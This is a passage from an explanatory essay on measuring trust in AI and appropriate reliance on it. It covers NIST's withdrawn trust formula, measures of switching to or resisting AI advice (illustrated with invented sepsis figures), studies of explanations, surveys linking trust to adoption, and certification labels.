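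Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative and leave several of its inputs, including how to rate risk, as research questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, raised more basic problems in its *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022). It pointed out that the draft did not define its nine terms. The formula also includes the doctor but not the patient, who may distrust the doctor even if the doctor trusts the system. And it has no term for whose interests the system serves. The institute wanted to add "loyalty" because a diagnostic system could work to cut the hospital's costs or reduce the doctor's liability at the patient's expense.

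The formula also measures only what users perceive. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) quotes researchers who warn that people with bad intentions can fool users into trusting a system that, for example, bases its decisions on prohibited personal attributes. Successfully fooling users would raise the score from NIST's formula. The formula can still describe how people come to trust a system, but it doesn't measure whether the system deserves that trust.

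NIST invited comments on the draft until 30 July 2021 and said a final version would follow, but it never published one. It withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason or naming a replacement in the notice. On the project's web page, NIST now describes the work as a foundation for its later research on measuring users' trust. In the risk management framework it published the same month as the withdrawal, NIST kept a list of characteristics but left out the equation.

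### Switching to good advice, resisting bad advice

Another approach is to ignore what people feel and count what they do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person make a decision alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed good advice or had already reached the same answer. The method sets aside cases where person and AI agree from the start and calculates two shares from the rest:

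- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose doctors make 100 decisions about whether a patient has sepsis, with these invented results:

| First answer and advice | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
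|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 30 | 18 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60%. In the other 12 cases the doctors stuck to a mistake the AI could have corrected, which is under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 80%, and the other three cases are over-reliance.

After seeing the AI's advice, the doctors are right 75 times, compared with the 60 times they would have been right alone. But the AI alone would also have been right 75 times, so a hospital interested only in accuracy could have let it decide. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if person and AI together do better than either would separately. These doctors needed one more correct decision to meet that standard.

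The number of right decisions can rise even if the doctors' judgement does not improve. Suppose a more persuasive screen makes them follow the AI more often whenever they disagree with it, and relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 80% while relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 60%. They now correct 24 of their 30 mistakes and keep nine of their 15 right answers, which makes 78 right decisions instead of 75. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, but they gain because this AI is usually right when the two disagree. With an AI that was usually wrong in those cases, the same screen would lower the number of right decisions.

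The two measures have limits. Schemmer and colleagues explain that nobody can detect mistakes that follow no pattern, and that if all the AI's mistakes were like that, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate. The method also fits a ward imperfectly, because an alarm often goes off before the nurse has formed an opinion. Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* identifies three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so readers can't safely compare results between studies by their labels.

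### Explanations, confidence scores and pauses

Schemmer and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve reliance. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

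With explanations, people switched to correct advice in 39% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% without them. They kept their own right answers 69% of the time, compared with 72% without explanations. The researchers conclude that explanations did more than make people follow the AI blindly, since the second figure did not change significantly. That may be too generous, because the sample was small and the results are also compatible with a fall of about ten points in the second figure, as large as the gain in the first. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than its members had done alone, so neither met the researchers' own standard. The two groups' average trust in the AI was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

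*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off in using examples to explain AI advice. People were 0.3% to 32.9% more likely to accept correct advice when explanations included examples than when explanations only highlighted features. But people who saw examples were also 1.0% to 24.6% less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw no explanation. The direction of both effects is clear, but the wide ranges leave their size uncertain.

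A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), tested an AI that draws on several kinds of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate verdict for each kind of input. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. People seem to have followed the AI a little more often whether or not it was right, like the doctors with the persuasive screen. Separating the verdicts measurably reduced how often people overrode bad advice, though it might have been expected to help them spot a weak verdict.

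How much people rely on an AI may depend more on what they look at than on whether they get an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave people both the AI's explanation and the evidence behind it. Those who used the explanation more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence reported relying on it less. The link with explanations was weak, and the study can't show what caused what, since people who already doubt an AI have more reason to look at its evidence. Still, a hospital ward that wants nurses to catch an AI alarm's mistakes might do better to show them the patient's blood pressure than a paragraph about why its score went up.

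Explanations do not reliably improve decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, which found no significant difference in people's performance with and without them. It adds that other remedies have drawbacks too. "Cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Teaching people about AI has worked for only some of them.

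Adjusting the remedy to each user's current level of trust looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports tests in which laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses saw an explanation supporting the AI's advice when their trust was low, and an argument against the advice when their trust was high. The largest effects were a 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance and a 20% improvement in the accuracy of decisions. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. Outside a laboratory, the software would have to keep estimating how much each user trusts it. A vendor could use those estimates to raise trust whenever it fell, whether or not the advice was good.

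Another common proposal is for systems to state their confidence. A sepsis alarm could show 90% confidence for one patient and 55% for another, which should help with resolution. In an older IBM Research experiment that VentureBeat describes, people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI, and seeing its confidence score increased their trust without improving their decisions. One possible reason is that the participants had no useful information that the AI lacked. If so, a confidence score would help an experienced nurse more than it helped them, because the nurse can see the patient.

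### Does lack of trust hold back adoption?

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" (quoted by Laux and colleagues). It proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to use the technology. The AI Act grew out of this plan, so the claim has been very influential.

Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, review more than 100 publications on AI and society and find a recurring fear of a vicious circle, in which people who distrust AI don't use it, unused AI gets too little data to improve, and poor AI earns even less trust. Cédric Villani's 2018 report to the French government similarly warned that widespread distrust would hold back AI's development and its potential benefits.

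The largest recent survey does not fit the claim well. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds (66%) said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one person in five used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries with comparable answers from a 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released, use had grown, while trust had fallen and worry had increased.

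This doesn't prove that trust is irrelevant, since use might have grown even faster if trust had held up. Comparisons between countries are also some evidence for the Commission's view. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced economies (57% against 39%) and more likely to use it. Lee and See report a similar, older finding that differences between countries in how much people trust each other accounted for over 64% of the variation in internet adoption. But countries differ in many other ways, such as wealth and the age of their populations, and high reported trust in AI may partly reflect a national tendency to trust in general or to give pollsters agreeable answers.

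Among individuals, trust predicts reliance only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but their stated willingness explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Lee and See give some reasons for the gap. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. On a ward or in an office, someone else may also have decided that staff will use it.

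Surveys could avoid much of the confusion by separating willingness to use a system from belief that it is safe. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe while thinking that the company behind it is careless with personal data. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and security, and that about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy. These employees already use AI, and the problem is that they rely on it more than their own stated trust would justify.

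Use can also lead to trust. In British focus groups in 2024, many people said they would want to see others using something as risky as a self-driving car before they tried it themselves. If most people think this way, trust follows adoption, at least for everyone but the earliest users.

Krüger and Wilson object mainly to what the claim encourages, and less to the evidence for it. They argue that when public trust is needed to collect data or open markets, documents come to treat it as a resource to extract and no longer address whether the systems deserve it. Their sample is selective, as they acknowledge, and they did not measure anyone's trust. But the incentive they describe is real, because a government that mainly wants more people to use AI can achieve this with better advertising, which is cheaper than better systems.

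### How the public understands assurance

The focus groups were part of *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the British government. Researchers brought 35 people together twice in small groups and asked what they made of the terms assurers use. With so few participants, the study can show how people reason but not how common their opinions are.

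Participants mostly trusted a product because they knew the brand, because friends used it or because the website looked professional, and seldom reasoned about tests. They assumed that somebody had checked the product. They liked certificates because these also saved them from investigating, and compared them with the lion stamp on British eggs. They cared more about who issued a certificate than about what the issuer had tested, and wanted an independent body with expertise in AI. The table gives the researchers' rating of how reassuring participants found six terms.

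| Term | Reassurance | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | High | Somebody looks for dangers and deals with them |
| Validation | High | An official, independent check |
| Performance testing | Medium | Something companies do to improve their own product |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon, with no sign of what anyone had checked |
| Bias audit | Low | Technical, and unclear about what the audit involves |
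| Conformity assessment | Low | Unclear what the AI has to conform to |

These reactions have little to do with how much each technique can establish, so they are a poor guide for assurers choosing between techniques. Formal verification can give the most certainty of the six but got a low rating, while risk assessment, which depends heavily on the judgement of whoever writes it, got a high one. Performance testing came in the middle. The researchers introduced different terms alongside different uses of AI, and formal verification appeared with driverless cars, so some of the low ratings may reflect fear of the use rather than doubts about the technique.

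Participants were more discerning about independence. They liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" least of the three kinds of certificate they saw, because they assumed the developer would be checking its own work. An outside body can certify a company, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, such a certificate would give them little information about the product.

How much a certificate mattered to participants depended on the risk. Nobody needed one to unlock a phone with their face. For self-driving cars, many of those less confident with technology said that even certification would not persuade them.

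*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a label can raise trust a lot from a low starting point and still leave it too low for someone to get into the car. In the interviews, people thought labels could settle worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well the AI worked.

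This experiment shows that labels raise trust, but it can't show whether the added trust goes to systems that deserve it, because participants were asked about systems that were only described to them and did not work with good and bad ones.

### When distrust of an official signal is reasonable

Laux and colleagues, citing the philosopher Naomi Scheman, note that it can be reasonable for a community that has faced discrimination to distrust an official signal. Such distrust can even be well calibrated, but an agency may see it as a failure of communication and try to correct it with a better leaflet.

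Suppose an agency certifies any diagnostic system that is right at least 80% of the time. One system is right for 85% of patients in the majority, who make up 90% of the population, and for 45% of patients in a minority. Its average is 81%, so it passes. The certificate is accurate for most people, but a minority patient who treats it as worthless is closer to the truth than one who believes it. That patient doesn't need statistics to distrust it, only the memory that earlier officials also declared things safe without checking them on people like them. Such gaps exist in practice, for example in skin-cancer software that works worse on dark skin.

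Even by this argument, a refusal can be unwise. If the agency has since changed its tests and the system works equally well for everyone, a patient who stays away loses the benefit of a good diagnosis, and the history that justified the distrust adds to the harm. But the agency still has to earn the trust. It could publish results for each group separately, refuse to certify any system that fails for one of them, and give members of those groups a say in what it tests. In the British focus groups, some participants from ethnic minorities were among the few who recognised bias as a risk of AI, which suggests that an agency would also learn something by asking them.

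### A label that raises trust in everything

Some labels may raise trust equally in good and bad systems, either because the test behind them is too easy or because people don't notice what it covers. The CE mark could have this effect if buyers read it as a sign of quality. Such a label doesn't change the products, but it can mislead people about them. The invented decisions about sepsis show that this can be harmless or harmful.

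Suppose a label makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when they disagree with it. With the AI in the earlier table, they correct six more of the 30 mistakes that the AI gets right, and switch to a wrong answer in three more of the 15 cases where they are right and the AI is wrong. The net gain is three right decisions in every 100. With a poor AI that is right only half the time, the doctors are wrong and the AI right in 15 cases, and the doctors are right and the AI wrong in 25. The same label then corrects three mistakes and causes five, for a net loss of two right decisions in every 100.

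If every AI on the market carried the label, the label would improve decisions on average as long as fewer than 60% of hospitals had the poor AI, which is some defence of a label that doesn't distinguish the good AI from the poor one. But patients in hospitals with the poor AI would get worse care because of the label, while the gains would go to patients elsewhere. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad, although missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than examining a healthy patient. A label that only the good AI could earn would bring the same gain without the loss, and it would give the maker of the poor one a reason to improve it.

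A survey of trust would not show whether a label helps, because trust goes up both in hospitals with good systems and in those with bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to give people good and bad systems, with and without the label, and count how often they switch to correct advice and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.
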